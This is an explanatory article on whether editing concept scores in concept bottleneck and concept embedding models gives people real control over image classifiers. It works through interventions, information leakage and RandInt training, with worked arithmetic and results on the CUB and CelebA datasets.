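# Do scalar concept labels give real control over uninterpretable embeddings?

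## Concept-based models and what an intervention promises

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first estimates which properties from a fixed, human-named list are present in the input, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. These properties are called concepts, such as "black wing" for a bird photograph or "bone spur" for a knee x-ray. Developers build CBMs mostly for images, with fields such as medicine in mind, where a specialist has to check a model's answer and may want to overrule part of it. An ordinary network doesn't let the specialist do this, because it computes the answer from pixels through a long series of numbers that nobody has named.

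Researchers were already using named attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, but networks that learned the whole task directly were soon more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived the use of named attributes. Its method resizes one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, and penalises the network during training whenever a unit disagrees with the concept's label.

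### From photograph to species

A concept-based model classifies a photograph of a black-billed cuckoo in two steps. First, the concept encoder turns the pixels into concept scores, each a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that a concept is present. The scores might be 0.96 for "white belly", 0.94 for "brown wing" and only 0.31 for "black bill", because a leaf covers half the head. The label predictor then receives only these scores. In the bird model of Koh and colleagues, it is a single linear layer that, for each species, multiplies every score by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model predicts the species with the highest total. As a simplified example, suppose the black-billed cuckoo's total is 6 times the "black bill" score and the yellow-billed cuckoo's total is always 3. The black-billed cuckoo's total is then 6 × 0.31 = 1.86, which is less than 3,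 so the model wrongly predicts a yellow-billed cuckoo.

A birder who can make out the bill replaces the predicted score of 0.31 with 1. The total rises to 6, and the model's answer changes to the correct species. In an intervention like this, a person replaces a predicted concept score with a chosen value, and the model recomputes its answer. The other scores don't change, and anyone can redo the arithmetic.

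Models differ in what the encoder passes to the label predictor. A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones. A soft CBM passes probabilities, so 0.31 and 0.45 can affect the answer differently even though both round to "absent". Other CBMs pass logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99, and it has no finite value when p is 0 or 1.

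There are three standard ways to train the two parts. In independent training, developers fit the concept encoder and the label predictor separately, using the true concept labels for both, and then connect them. In sequential training, they fit the encoder first and then fit the label predictor on the encoder's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, they fit both at once on a weighted sum of concept errors and answer errors, so training to predict the species can also change the concept scores.

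### The bird photographs behind much of the evidence

Most comparisons of these variants use the same dataset of bird photographs, called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid online workers to mark 312 binary attributes on each. The attributes fall into 28 groups, and 15 of the attributes describe belly colour. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB.

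The raw attribute labels are noisy. Each comes from a single worker with no special knowledge of birds, and one worker may call a belly "red" when another would call it "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They also dropped attributes that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, which left the 112 concepts that many later studies use. This cleaning matters for claims about control because the "true" value that an experimenter supplies in a simulated correction describes the species and may not match the individual bird in the picture, which could be a juvenile or a drab female. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic for this reason and because their simulated expert never makes a mistake.

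On the dataset's official page, Caltech warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, a large photograph collection that developers commonly use to pretrain networks, so a network may have already trained on some of the test images. Any resulting bias affects the absolute accuracy figures more than comparisons between models with the same pretraining.

With the 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues measured species error rates of 24.0 percent for independent training, 24.3 percent for sequential and 19.9 percent for joint, against 17.5 percent for an ordinary network of the same shape. Concept errors were around 3 percent in all three, which still leaves a birder three or four wrong concepts to correct in a typical photograph. The joint model's lower species error is less reassuring than it looks, because joint training could shift the concept scores towards whatever helped predict the species.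 Passing probabilities instead of zeros and ones matters less here. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports recent CUB runs in which soft and hard CBMs both named about 67 percent of the birds correctly.

### What people want from an intervention

The first use of an intervention is to correct a mistake. A radiologist who sees that the model has scored an x-ray artifact as a bone spur can correct the score and get a revised grade for the patient's arthritis. In the knee experiments of Koh and colleagues, supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Users can also intervene before the model makes a mistake. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that a radiologist can give the model a finding as a hint before it processes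 the image, and that such knowledge can't practically be expressed in pixels.

The second use is to ask "what if" questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if its score for a narrow joint space were low. The user wants to learn how the prediction depends on the concept rather than to correct an error.

In both cases the edit changes only the model's internal numbers, not anything in the world. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, so supplying the correct value for "swelling" can improve the model's grade even if inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis. Retouching the photograph so that the encoder detects a different concept is a separate procedure from intervention, which Skirzyński and colleagues call manipulation.

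Editing a concept score can change the answer only if the network uses that score to compute the answer. Many networks predict concepts and the answer side by side from the same internal features, so changing a concept score has no effect on the answer, even if the scores are accurate. Other networks use the concept scores but also keep a direct path from the image to the answer. Edits then have some effect, but Koh and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly change a single concept, since the direct path may carry information about the same concept. If "black bill" is set to 0, for example, information about the black bill may still reach the answer from the image. A strict bottleneck prevents this by construction, but it can reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on how good the list of concepts is.

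### When the list of concepts is too short

Information theory makes that loss exact, and many later measurements use it. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer. For an unknown answer Y, it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers. With four equally common species, H(Y) is 2 bits. If two of the four have a black bill, learning the true value of the concept C, "black bill", leaves two equally likely candidates, so the remaining uncertainty, written H(Y | C), is 1 bit. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty: I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C) = 1 bit. A second concept, present in exactly one species of each pair, would remove the last bit.

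With "black bill" alone, the concept set is incomplete because it does not determine the species even when every value in it is correct. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write this as H(Y | C) > 0. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead consider how much the input X adds once the concepts are known, written I(Y; X | C). If a clear photograph always settles the species, the two quantities are equal, and both are 1 bit in the example. If the photograph is too blurred to give any information about the species, H(Y | C) stays positive but I(Y; X | C) is zero, because no model could use the photograph to improve its prediction.

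Havasi and colleagues also turn the idea into a completeness score, the information that the concepts give about the answer divided by the information that the concepts and input give together. The four-species example scores one half. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had instead proposed using accuracy, based on how often the best possible predictor can name the right label from the concept scores alone, compared with random guessing. Accuracy is easier to measure, but Havasi and colleagues object that a good result does not show that the concepts capture everything relevant in the input.

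Concept lists are usually short in practice, because every extra concept requires another label per image and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. A short list can greatly reduce accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB to 22 concepts, an independently trained CBM classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A model whose label predictor also received 500 extra numbers without concept labels reached 73.3 percent.

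According to *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), a model with a narrow bottleneck can predict either the concepts or the answer well, but not both. Sometimes training gets around this trade-off without anyone intending it. In a toy experiment in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a CBM had labels for only two of the three concepts in its task and a light penalty on concept errors, and it seemed to pass information beyond those two concepts through the bottleneck. Developers can also avoid the trade-off deliberately by widening the bottleneck, for instance by giving each concept a vector instead of a single number. Concept embedding models, which use the concept score to mix two such vectors, are the best-known example.

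### What the number controls when the answer comes from a vector

When each concept has a vector, the concept score is only a number computed from that vector or used to adjust it. In Espinosa Zarlenga's general scheme, a scoring function maps the vector to a number between 0 and 1, and an intervention must do the reverse, finding a vector that matches a score of 1, for example. This is trivial when a concept is represented by a single number, because the score is the representation. With a vector, there is usually no unique solution. Suppose the score depended only on the sum of two coordinates. Then (3, 1) and (1, 3) would have the same score for "black bill", but a label predictor that weighs the coordinates differently could return a different species for each. The user therefore chooses only the score, and a rule built into the model chooses the vector. *V-CEM* (De Santis, 2025) accordingly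 treats replacing a concept's value and replacing its embedding as two kinds of intervention.

Concept labels do little to determine the vector, since they only penalise a wrong score. Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) argue in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* that training on labels constrains the concept predictions but not how the features behind them are organised. In one of their examples, they masked the relevant parts of a hummingbird in a photograph. The logits of several affected concepts rose when they should have fallen, and the model still named the right species.

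When the label predictor computes the answer from a vector that nobody can read, it is unclear what changing the concept's number controls. "Real control" could mean any of the following, and evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for another.

- The answer responds: changing the score changes the output at all.
- The answer moves as the concept warrants: more "black bill" favours black-billed species.
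- Nothing else changes: the edit leaves alone whatever the user did not mean to alter.
- The effect is predictable across inputs: an edit that works on one photograph works the same way on the next.
- The effect survives unfamiliar inputs: it still holds for pictures unlike those in the training data.

Even the weakest of these can fail. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) tested hybrid CBMs, which add unlabelled numbers to the ordinary concept scores. These models predicted concepts about as well as their rivals, but correcting the concepts had little effect on the models' accuracy. The third is a debatable goal. A black crown usually comes with a black throat, and Park considers it a defect of standard CBMs that correcting one does not change the other.

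Verghese and colleagues ask that interventions have "predictable and beneficial" effects for a person overseeing a model. The field's usual measure, intervenability, is not enough to establish this. It measures how much supplying true concept values improves the model's answers, and researchers normally report it as an average over a test set. If a correction fixes 12 wrong answers in a hundred photographs and spoils 5 right ones, accuracy rises by 7 points, but a birder with one photograph still cannot tell whether the correction fixed or spoiled the answer.

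## Setting a concept that is stored as one number

If a concept is represented by only one number, an intervention can overwrite that number with the user's value, as long as both are on the same scale. For their knee x-ray model, Koh and colleagues rescaled radiologists' grades for findings such as bone spurs to a common average and spread, then trained the concept encoder to predict the rescaled grades, so the predictions and grades share a scale. To correct a finding, they replaced the prediction with the radiologist's value. Probabilities are just as easy to overwrite, since 1 means "present" and 0 means "absent".

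Logits are harder to set, and the sequential and joint bird models use them. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a probability, and its inverse gives the logit for a chosen probability. For a probability of 1, that logit is infinite. Every species with a non-zero weight on the concept then gets an infinite total, and if two corrections push a total in opposite directions, their sum is undefined. Choosing a probability just below 1 avoids the infinity but makes the edit arbitrary. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a logit of 9.2 and 0.999999 to 13.8. A birder would call both certain, but the second moves the totals much further.

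### The percentile rule

Koh and colleagues instead used values that the encoder produces. They collected each concept's logits over the training data, then set the logit to the 95th percentile for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Suppose these percentiles are 3 and −5 for "black bill". The cuckoo with the half-hidden head has a score of 0.31, or a logit of −0.8. This logit changes to 3 (a probability of about 0.95) if the birder marks the bill as black, or to −5 (about 0.007) if the birder marks it as not black.

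The percentiles are computed from all the training photographs, whether or not the bird has the concept, so the rule works better for some concepts than for others. The average concept in the bird data is present in roughly one photograph in ten. If the encoder ranks the photographs correctly, the 95th percentile is a typical value for birds with that concept. But some concepts may belong to only 10 of the 200 species, the fewest that the cleaned dataset allows. Such a concept is present in about 5 percent of photographs, so even with a correct ranking, its 95th percentile lies at the border between the lowest logits for birds that have it and the highest logits for birds that don't. Marking the concept "present" could then set its logit to an ambiguous value.

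Koh and colleagues call the rule "ad-hoc" and suspect that it partly explains why corrections helped their sequential and joint bird models less than the independent one. To check, they trained another joint model whose label predictor took probabilities from a sigmoid, so they could set a concept to 0 or 1 directly. Corrections worked better, but the species error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent, perhaps because the sigmoid makes training harder.

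The simulated birder also answers for a whole group of concepts at a time. If the birder says the wing is black, the program sets "black wing" to present and every other wing colour to absent. If the wing is out of view, the program sets all wing colours to absent, according to the paper's appendix. The measured benefit of one "correction" can therefore come from changing several numbers, some of which only indicate that a part is hidden.

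### Why the effect is predictable

With a linear label predictor, anyone can work out what an edit will do before making it. Write r_j for the number that represents concept j, w_kj for the weight that species k gives it, and b_k for a constant. The total for species k is

s_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj r_j.

Replacing r_i with a new value r_i′ leaves every other term alone, so subtracting the old total from the new one gives

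change in s_k = w_ki (r_i′ − r_i).

If the black-billed cuckoo has a weight of 0.9 on "black bill" and the yellow-billed cuckoo has a weight of −0.4, the edit from −0.8 to 3 raises the black-billed cuckoo's total by 3.8 × 0.9 = 3.42 and lowers the yellow-billed cuckoo's by 3.8 × 0.4 = 1.52. The difference between the two totals shifts by 4.94 in the black-billed cuckoo's favor. If the black-billed cuckoo was behind by less than that, it now scores higher than the yellow-billed cuckoo.

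Because the weights are the same for every photograph, raising "black bill" always moves the total in the same direction, up if the weight is positive and down if it is negative, whatever else is in the picture. How much the total changes depends on the old value, and whether the answer changes depends on how far apart the totals were. A developer can also use the formula to look for weights with the wrong sign without running any test images.

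This guarantee does not hold for every CBM with one number per concept. The label predictor in the x-ray model is a small three-layer network, so the effect of adding a bone spur can depend on the other findings. Koh and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, which makes the effect of a correction easy to calculate but does not guarantee that the correction will improve the answer. Accuracy before correction hardly changed, but corrections became less effective, and the researchers could not explain why.

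### How one number can carry more than its concept

The formula shows how strongly the answer depends on the number called "black bill", but that number may also reflect things other than black bills. Information leakage is any information in a concept representation beyond what the true label contains, and a single number can hold a lot of it.

Two photographs of birds with black bills might score 0.95 and 0.99 for that concept, and both scores would be right. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −ln p, where p is the score, which gives 0.051 for the first photograph and 0.010 for the second. The joint bird model multiplied concept penalties by 0.01, so the difference would add only about 0.0004 to its training loss, before a further adjustment for rare concepts. As logits, though, the two scores are 2.9 and 4.6, far enough apart for the label predictor to distinguish two species.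 If it helps predict the species, joint training can therefore push one kind of black-billed bird towards 0.95 and another towards 0.99 with almost no loss of concept accuracy. A birder who then confirms that the bill is black replaces both values with the same number, which erases the distinction.

Researchers noticed such problems soon after CBMs became popular. In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, questioned whether the models were as interpretable and correctable as their developers hoped. In the same year *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* traced several failures to soft concept values. One of its examples uses the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, in a dataset that has no 4s or 5s. Both labels are always 0 and so contain no information about the answer, but the soft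 scores still can, because a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 1 does. The paper suggests using this to check the concept list, which may be wrong for the task if soft values predict the answer better than hard ones.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ran a cleaner test on artificial data whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the answer. A CBM with soft values still reached high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. With hard values its accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should have. The experiment also expressed uncertainty by running the network many times with random units switched off and averaging the results. Averaging soft predictions again gave higher accuracy than averaging hard ones, so the extra information seemed to survive the averaging.

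Leakage can also spread across the whole set of concepts. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot et al., 2026) describes a "linearity problem" that lets recent CBMs bypass the bottleneck entirely. Such a bypass can arise when the concept logits are a linear function of the network's features, z = Ah, and the totals are a linear function of the logits, s = Wz. Then s = WAh, so the totals are a linear function of the features. If there are as many concepts as features and A is invertible, W can be trained to produce any linear classifier of those features, whatever the concepts are. The fixed-weight formula still holds exactly in such a model, but the weight on "black bill" may have little to do with black bills.

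### Equal accuracy, different responses

Koh and colleagues concluded that a model's accuracy on concepts and severity is not enough to judge how well corrections will work. In the x-ray experiments, the models with linear and three-layer label predictors were about equally accurate on both until someone corrected a finding. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) instead measure leakage directly in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, with one score for leaked information about the answer and another for leakage between concepts. They found that these scores strongly predict how models behave under intervention, and better than existing measures do.

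The training method also matters. When Koh and colleagues gave concept errors too little weight in joint training, supplying the true values slightly increased the model's error. The other training methods differed less. The independent model did slightly worse than the joint one without corrections, with a typical error of 0.435 against 0.418, but it did better once all ten findings were corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true values, the same kind of input a correction supplies.

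### What a leak-free model gives up

A hard CBM with independent training is the safest version of this design. Its label predictor learns only from true zeros and ones, so it cannot learn to treat 0.95 differently from 0.99. Its encoder learns only from concept labels, so nothing pushes it to encode the species. Hard values without independent training give less protection. *Promises and Pitfalls* warns that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take, and joint training could still push an encoder to output zeros and ones that help predict the species but match the concept labels less accurately.

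A hard model loses accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. If "black bill" is the only concept for the four equally common species from earlier, two of which have black bills, a hard model can name at most half of the birds correctly, even with a perfect encoder. A soft model could do much better by giving each species its own range of scores.

That advantage disappears once someone corrects the score. If every concept is a single number and a user sets all of them to their true values, the label predictor receives no other information about the photograph. Its accuracy then can't exceed that of the best predictor that uses only those values, which is 50 percent in this example. A soft model that named 90 percent of the birds correctly would drop to 50 percent or less after these corrections. If the user corrects only some of the concepts, leaked information remains only in the uncorrected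 numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage in such incomplete settings. He compared the weights that linear label predictors gave to the concepts in leaky and leak-free models, and concluded that it was unclear in what sense the leaky models were less interpretable. He adds that an explanation can be useful even if it covers only part of the model's reasoning, and that leaky models can respond well to corrections if developers train them to. These are reasonable arguments for letting extra information through, but weaker ones for storing it in the numbers that users overwrite.

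### Does the percentile rule break Bayes' rule?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, makes a more basic objection. A CBM learns to go from a logit to a concept, but an intervention has to go the other way, from a concept to a logit. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to reverse the direction:

p(z | c) = p(c | z) p(z) / p(c).

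The distribution p(z | c) gives how common each logit is among photographs with concept value c. It depends on how common each logit is overall, p(z), which the inverse sigmoid does not use.

Suppose, for example, that the encoder gives "black bill" a logit of −2 in 50 percent of photographs, 1 in 40 percent and 4 in 10 percent, and that the corresponding probabilities (0.12, 0.73 and 0.98) are accurate. Multiplying each probability by its frequency gives 0.060, 0.292 and 0.098, which add up to 0.450. So among birds with a black bill, 13 percent have a logit of −2, 65 percent have 1 and 22 percent have 4, for an average of about 1.26. The inverse sigmoid would set the logit to infinity, and the percentile rule would set it to 4, which most black-billed birds don't reach. If the logit starts at −2 and has a weight of 0.9, the percentile rule raises the species' total by 5.4, while averaging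 over the logits of black-billed birds raises it by 2.9.

The paper argues that p(z) is hard to estimate. This seems overstated for a single number, since a developer could average the logits of all training photographs labelled "black bill". The harder problem is that these logits vary, and in a leaky model they vary partly because they encode information other than bill colour. No single replacement value can then change the concept and leave that other information unchanged.

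One of the paper's experiments shows this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The model had to tell animals from vehicles, using eight of the classes as concepts and leaving out "bird" and "airplane". The correct concept values for both birds and airplanes were therefore all zeros. A true bottleneck should have left the model unsure whether either was an animal or a vehicle, but the CBM classified them confidently. When the experimenters set the concepts to match a different class from the one in the picture, the CBM's predictions became less confident for some classes. They attribute this to leftover information in the logits. A variant they trained to remove such information showed much less of either effect.

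The paper also criticises the inverse sigmoid for requiring every concept to be split into yes-or-no questions. On an artificial dataset with four classes of unequal size, separate yes-or-no classifiers favoured the most common class and in some regions gave two classes probabilities close to 1 at the same time. A bird model with the same fault could score a bill as both black and yellow, and correcting only "black bill" would leave the contradiction in place. Setting all the related concepts together, as Koh and colleagues did, removes the contradiction.

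## Concept embedding models: a number that switches between two vectors

When a single number holds both a concept's value and extra information about the photograph, correcting the value erases the extra information. A concept embedding model (CEM) stores the two separately. For each concept, it computes two vectors from the photograph and a score between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each vector reaches the label predictor. The user can change the score but not the vectors.

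### How the score mixes two vectors

The design comes from *Concept Embedding Models*. Its bird model begins with an ordinary image network that reduces the photograph to a short list of numbers, the hidden code h. For every concept, the model then generates two vectors from h, each with a single layer of its own:

c⁺ = a(W⁺h + b⁺)

c⁻ = a(W⁻h + b⁻)

Here W and b are learned weights and constants, and a is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. For "black bill", the designers intend c⁺ to represent a black bill and c⁻ a bill of some other colour. The model computes both vectors for every photograph, even when the bill is plainly yellow.

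A scoring function then reads the two vectors together and returns the concept score:

p = σ(u⁺·c⁺ + u⁻·c⁻ + b),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. The original model saves parameters by using the same weights u⁺ and u⁻ for all concepts. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) trained CEMs with a separate scoring function for each concept instead.

The score mixes the two vectors into one:

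ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

If p is 0.1, the mixed vector is one tenth c⁺ and nine tenths c⁻. The model concatenates the mixed vectors of all concepts and passes them to the label predictor, which is again a single linear layer. The bird model has 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, so its label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, compared with 112 in a scalar CBM. Vectors of 8 to 16 numbers were enough in the original tests, and longer ones did not make corrections work better.

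Developers train all the parts jointly to minimize a weighted sum of answer error and concept error. The concept error depends only on p, so it is low whenever the scoring function can tell black bills from other bills using both vectors together. It doesn't require c⁺ alone to represent "black bill". The mixing pushes c⁺ towards that meaning, because c⁺ dominates the label predictor's input only when p is close to 1.

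The vectors can also hold much more than the concept. In the original bird experiments, the hidden code h has 16 numbers, as many as each vector. The function a is reversible, so if the matrix W⁺ is also invertible, we can recover all of h from c⁺. The "black bill" vector can therefore hold everything the image network passed on about the photograph.

### Changing the score

Suppose the model gives "black bill" a score of 0.1 and a birder changes it to 1. The mixed vector changes from 0.1 c⁺ + 0.9 c⁻ to c⁺. Setting the score to 0 would have produced c⁻. The model needs no percentile rule for this because it has already computed both vectors.

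*Learning to Receive Help* uses the same mixing formula for scalar models. A CBM that passes probabilities has c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0 for every photograph. When a user corrects a CBM that passes logits, c⁺ and c⁻ are the two values from the percentile rule. In all these scalar models, a correction replaces the concept's representation with a constant, whereas in a CEM it replaces it with a vector the network computed from the photograph it misjudged. The birder's correction doesn't change the CEM's c⁺ or c⁻, so running the scoring function on them again would still return 0.1.

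This helps when the concept list is short. In the earlier example with four species, a corrected scalar model can identify at most half of the birds, while a CEM can in principle identify all of them. This is because c⁺ may differ between the two black-billed species, and the correction doesn't remove that difference. *Learning to Receive Help* describes this difference as leaked information that the model can still use after an intervention.

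### RandInt: random corrections during training

A CEM trained only on its own predicted scores may respond poorly when a user supplies a 0 or a 1. *Concept Embedding Models* therefore adds a training method called RandInt. For each concept in each training photograph, the program has a 0.25 probability of replacing the predicted score with the true label. It then mixes the vectors as usual. In the bird model, this replaces an average of 28 of the 112 scores. After training, the model uses its own scores unless a person changes them.

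RandInt also changes how much the answer error trains each vector. Training adjusts each part of a network in proportion to its gradient, which is how much the error would change if that part changed slightly. Let g be the gradient of the answer error with respect to the mixed vector. By the chain rule, c⁺ receives p g and c⁻ receives (1 − p) g. If the bill is black but the model gives it a score of 0.1, c⁻ receives nine tenths of g, so training adjusts the "not black" vector to help identify a black-billed bird. When RandInt replaces the 0.1 with 1, c⁺ receives all of g and c⁻ receives none. Both vectors still receive a gradient from the concept label error through the scoring function.

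Replacing the score p with a fixed 0 or 1 also stops the answer error from pushing p up or down for that concept and training step. Without the replacement, the error can push p in whichever direction would help predict the species, by an amount that depends on g·(c⁺ − c⁻).

In a scalar model, the same trick replaces the concept's only number with a constant, which cuts off all feedback from the answer to the encoder for that concept. In a CEM, that feedback can still improve the vector that the user's value would select.

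On the bird data, raising the replacement probability slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected but made corrections more effective, and the benefit levelled off at around 0.25. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) still used that value. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), which adds sub-concepts below the labelled concepts, also trains with RandInt and swaps vectors in the same way to correct a top-level concept.

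### The same edit has different effects on different photographs

With a linear label predictor, the effect of an edit follows from the mixing formula. Let w_ki be the list of weights that species k gives to the vector of concept i, and b_k a constant. The total for species k is

s_k = b_k + Σ_i w_ki·ĉ_i.

The mixed vector can also be written as ĉ_i = c_i⁻ + p_i (c_i⁺ − c_i⁻). If a user changes the score from p_i to v, only the second part changes, so

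change in s_k = (v − p_i) w_ki·(c_i⁺(x) − c_i⁻(x)).

The x appears because both vectors depend on the photograph. In a scalar model with a linear label predictor, the corresponding factor is a fixed weight that anyone can look up. In a concept embedding model, it is a fixed list of weights multiplied by the difference between the two vectors, which the network computes for each photograph.

In this example with invented numbers, each vector has two coordinates, weighted 1 and 3 for the species. The model's score for "black bill" is 0.1 in all three photographs, and the birder changes each score to 1. The totals include only this concept's part of the sum.

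| Photograph | c⁺ | c⁻ | Total at 0.1 | Total at 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 3.2 | 5.0 | +1.8 |
| B | (0.3, −1) | (0, −1) | −2.97 | −2.70 | +0.27 |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.9 | 2.0 | −0.9 |

For photograph A, the mixed vector at 0.1 is (0.2, 1), which gives 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 3.2. At 1 it is (2, 1), which gives 5.0, so the correction raises the species' score by 1.8. The same correction has less than a sixth of that effect on photograph B, and it lowers the score on photograph C. The architecture allows cases like C, and a developer can't find them by checking the signs of the weights.

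The second coordinate is the same in c⁺ and c⁻, so the score doesn't affect it. That coordinate adds 3 to the total for photographs A and C and subtracts 3 for photograph B. The user can move the total between 3 and 5 in A, but only between −3 and −2.7 in B, so no setting of "black bill" can bring B's total into A's range.

Collecting the terms that the user can and can't change gives another way to see the model:

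s_k = B_k(x) + Σ_i S_ki(x) p_i.

Here B_k(x) = b_k + Σ_i w_ki·c_i⁻(x) is a starting total, and S_ki(x) = w_ki·(c_i⁺(x) − c_i⁻(x)) is the weight on concept i. This is the formula of a scalar CBM, except that the network computes a new starting total and new weights for each photograph. The user controls the scores p_i but not B_k(x) or S_ki(x).

The effect of an edit is still predictable for a given photograph. The software could compute S_ki(x) and show the birder the effect of each correction before the birder makes it. The effects of several corrections would add up, as they do in a scalar model with a linear label predictor. But the birder can't learn from one photograph how strongly "black bill" will count in the next.

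### How well true values improved the answers

The researchers adopted vectors because concept lists were short. A hybrid model can use unlabelled numbers to make up for missing concepts, but correcting a concept doesn't change those numbers. The CEM was meant to attach the extra capacity to the concepts, so that correcting a concept would change a whole vector.

*Concept Embedding Models* compared these options on the bird photographs in CUB and the celebrity photographs in CelebA, which have 40 yes-or-no attributes. The researchers took the eight CelebA attributes closest to an even split and made each of their 256 combinations a class. They gave the models labels for only six of the eight, so even six correct values leave four possible classes. To make the comparison fair, they had the hybrid and concept embedding models pass on the same number of values. On CUB, the hybrid passed 112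 scores and 1,680 unlabelled numbers.

Before any corrections, the models classified these percentages of test photographs correctly:

| Model | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.1 | 24.2 |
| Soft CBM | 73.0 | 25.1 |
| Hybrid CBM | 70.7 | 30.2 |
| CEM | 77.1 | 30.6 |
| Same network without concept labels | 73.4 | 26.8 |

The researchers then supplied true values for randomly chosen concepts, in 28 groups on CUB, and plotted accuracy against the number of corrections. On CelebA, the CEM improved far more than the scalar models, and even scalar models with sequential or independent training improved only modestly. This fits the design of the task, since a scalar model given all six true values can only guess the most common of the four remaining classes, while the CEM's vectors can still contain information about the two missing attributes.

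On CUB, by contrast, the full list of 112 concepts describes the species well, and soft CBMs with joint or independent training tended to respond better to true concept values than the CEM did. Only the sequentially trained version did worse than the CEM. So vectors made corrections more effective when the concept list was incomplete, but had no clear advantage over plain numbers when it was complete. The hybrid model soon fell behind even the scalar models as the number of corrections grew.

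RandInt made the CEM much more responsive to true values, and with it the CEM overtook the scalar models on CelebA when the researchers set most of the concepts. They also trained the other models with RandInt to see whether the method alone explained the gap. It improved the scalar models slightly on CUB but made them respond worse to corrections on CelebA, and the hybrid stayed far behind the CEM. They suggest that when a scalar model has an incomplete concept list, RandInt acts like random noise on the concept and may teach the label predictor to rely on it less. When the list is complete, replacing more and more scores with true labels brings joint training closer to independent training, which already produces models that respond well to corrections.

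The comparison with the hybrid is the most informative because both models had equal capacity and similar concept accuracy. It shows that where a model stores extra information affects how much corrections help. But an average gain in accuracy doesn't explain why a correction helped. Setting "black bill" to 1 may help because the label predictor has learned what a black bill implies, or because c⁺ contains better evidence of the species than the mixture did.

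A later comparison without corrections also suggests that the CEM's advantage depends on the concept list. In *Learning to Receive Help*, a CEM named 79.0 percent of the birds correctly with all 112 concepts, and a joint CBM that passed logits named 78.2 percent correctly. With only 22 concepts, the CEM still reached 75.5 percent. The joint CBM reached 68.4 percent, though its results varied widely between runs, and an independently trained CBM reached 44.8 percent.

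Cutting the concepts from 112 to 22 lowers accuracy only slightly, so labeling can cost less. The result is less encouraging for control, because a model that classifies birds almost as well without most of the concept labels must be getting much of its information from something other than the listed concepts.

### Why a linear layer doesn't explain the answer

*Concept Embedding Models* calls the label predictor interpretable because it is linear. That is a fair description of a scalar CBM, where each weight applies to a named concept. In the bird CEM, each species has 1,792 weights on coordinates that have no names. A weight on a single coordinate has no meaning of its own, because a developer could rotate the coordinates of a vector and adjust the weights to match without changing any answer.

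Adding up the 16 products for a concept gives its total contribution, but this can also mislead. In the invented example, photographs A and B both have a "black bill" score of 0.1, but the concept contributes 3.2 to one and −2.97 to the other. A user who sees only the scores would think that the model scored the two bills the same and that they contributed equally.

One of the paper's artificial tasks shows the problem clearly. The input is two numbers between 0 and 1, the two concepts are whether each number exceeds 0.5, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one does. The concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of two scores can separate the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Hard and soft CBMs with a linear label predictor were right about 51 percent of the time, little better than chance. The CEM, also with a linear label predictor, was right 99.2 percent of the time. If its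 vectors had been the same for every input, it would have failed too. The network must therefore have combined the two concepts earlier, while computing the vectors, where nobody can see how it did so.

There is more than one way to do that, and the differences matter for control. The vectors for the first concept might encode whether the second concept is present. Switching the first score from 0 to 1 could then turn a "yes" into a "no" exactly when it should. Or c⁺ and c⁻ might both encode the answer, and then switching the score would do nothing. Both models could have perfect concept scores and perfect accuracy. RandInt doesn't rule out the second model, because it supplies only true values, and for those the stored answer is already correct. Using a supplied value improves the model's training performance only when the photograph leaves the answer in doubt.

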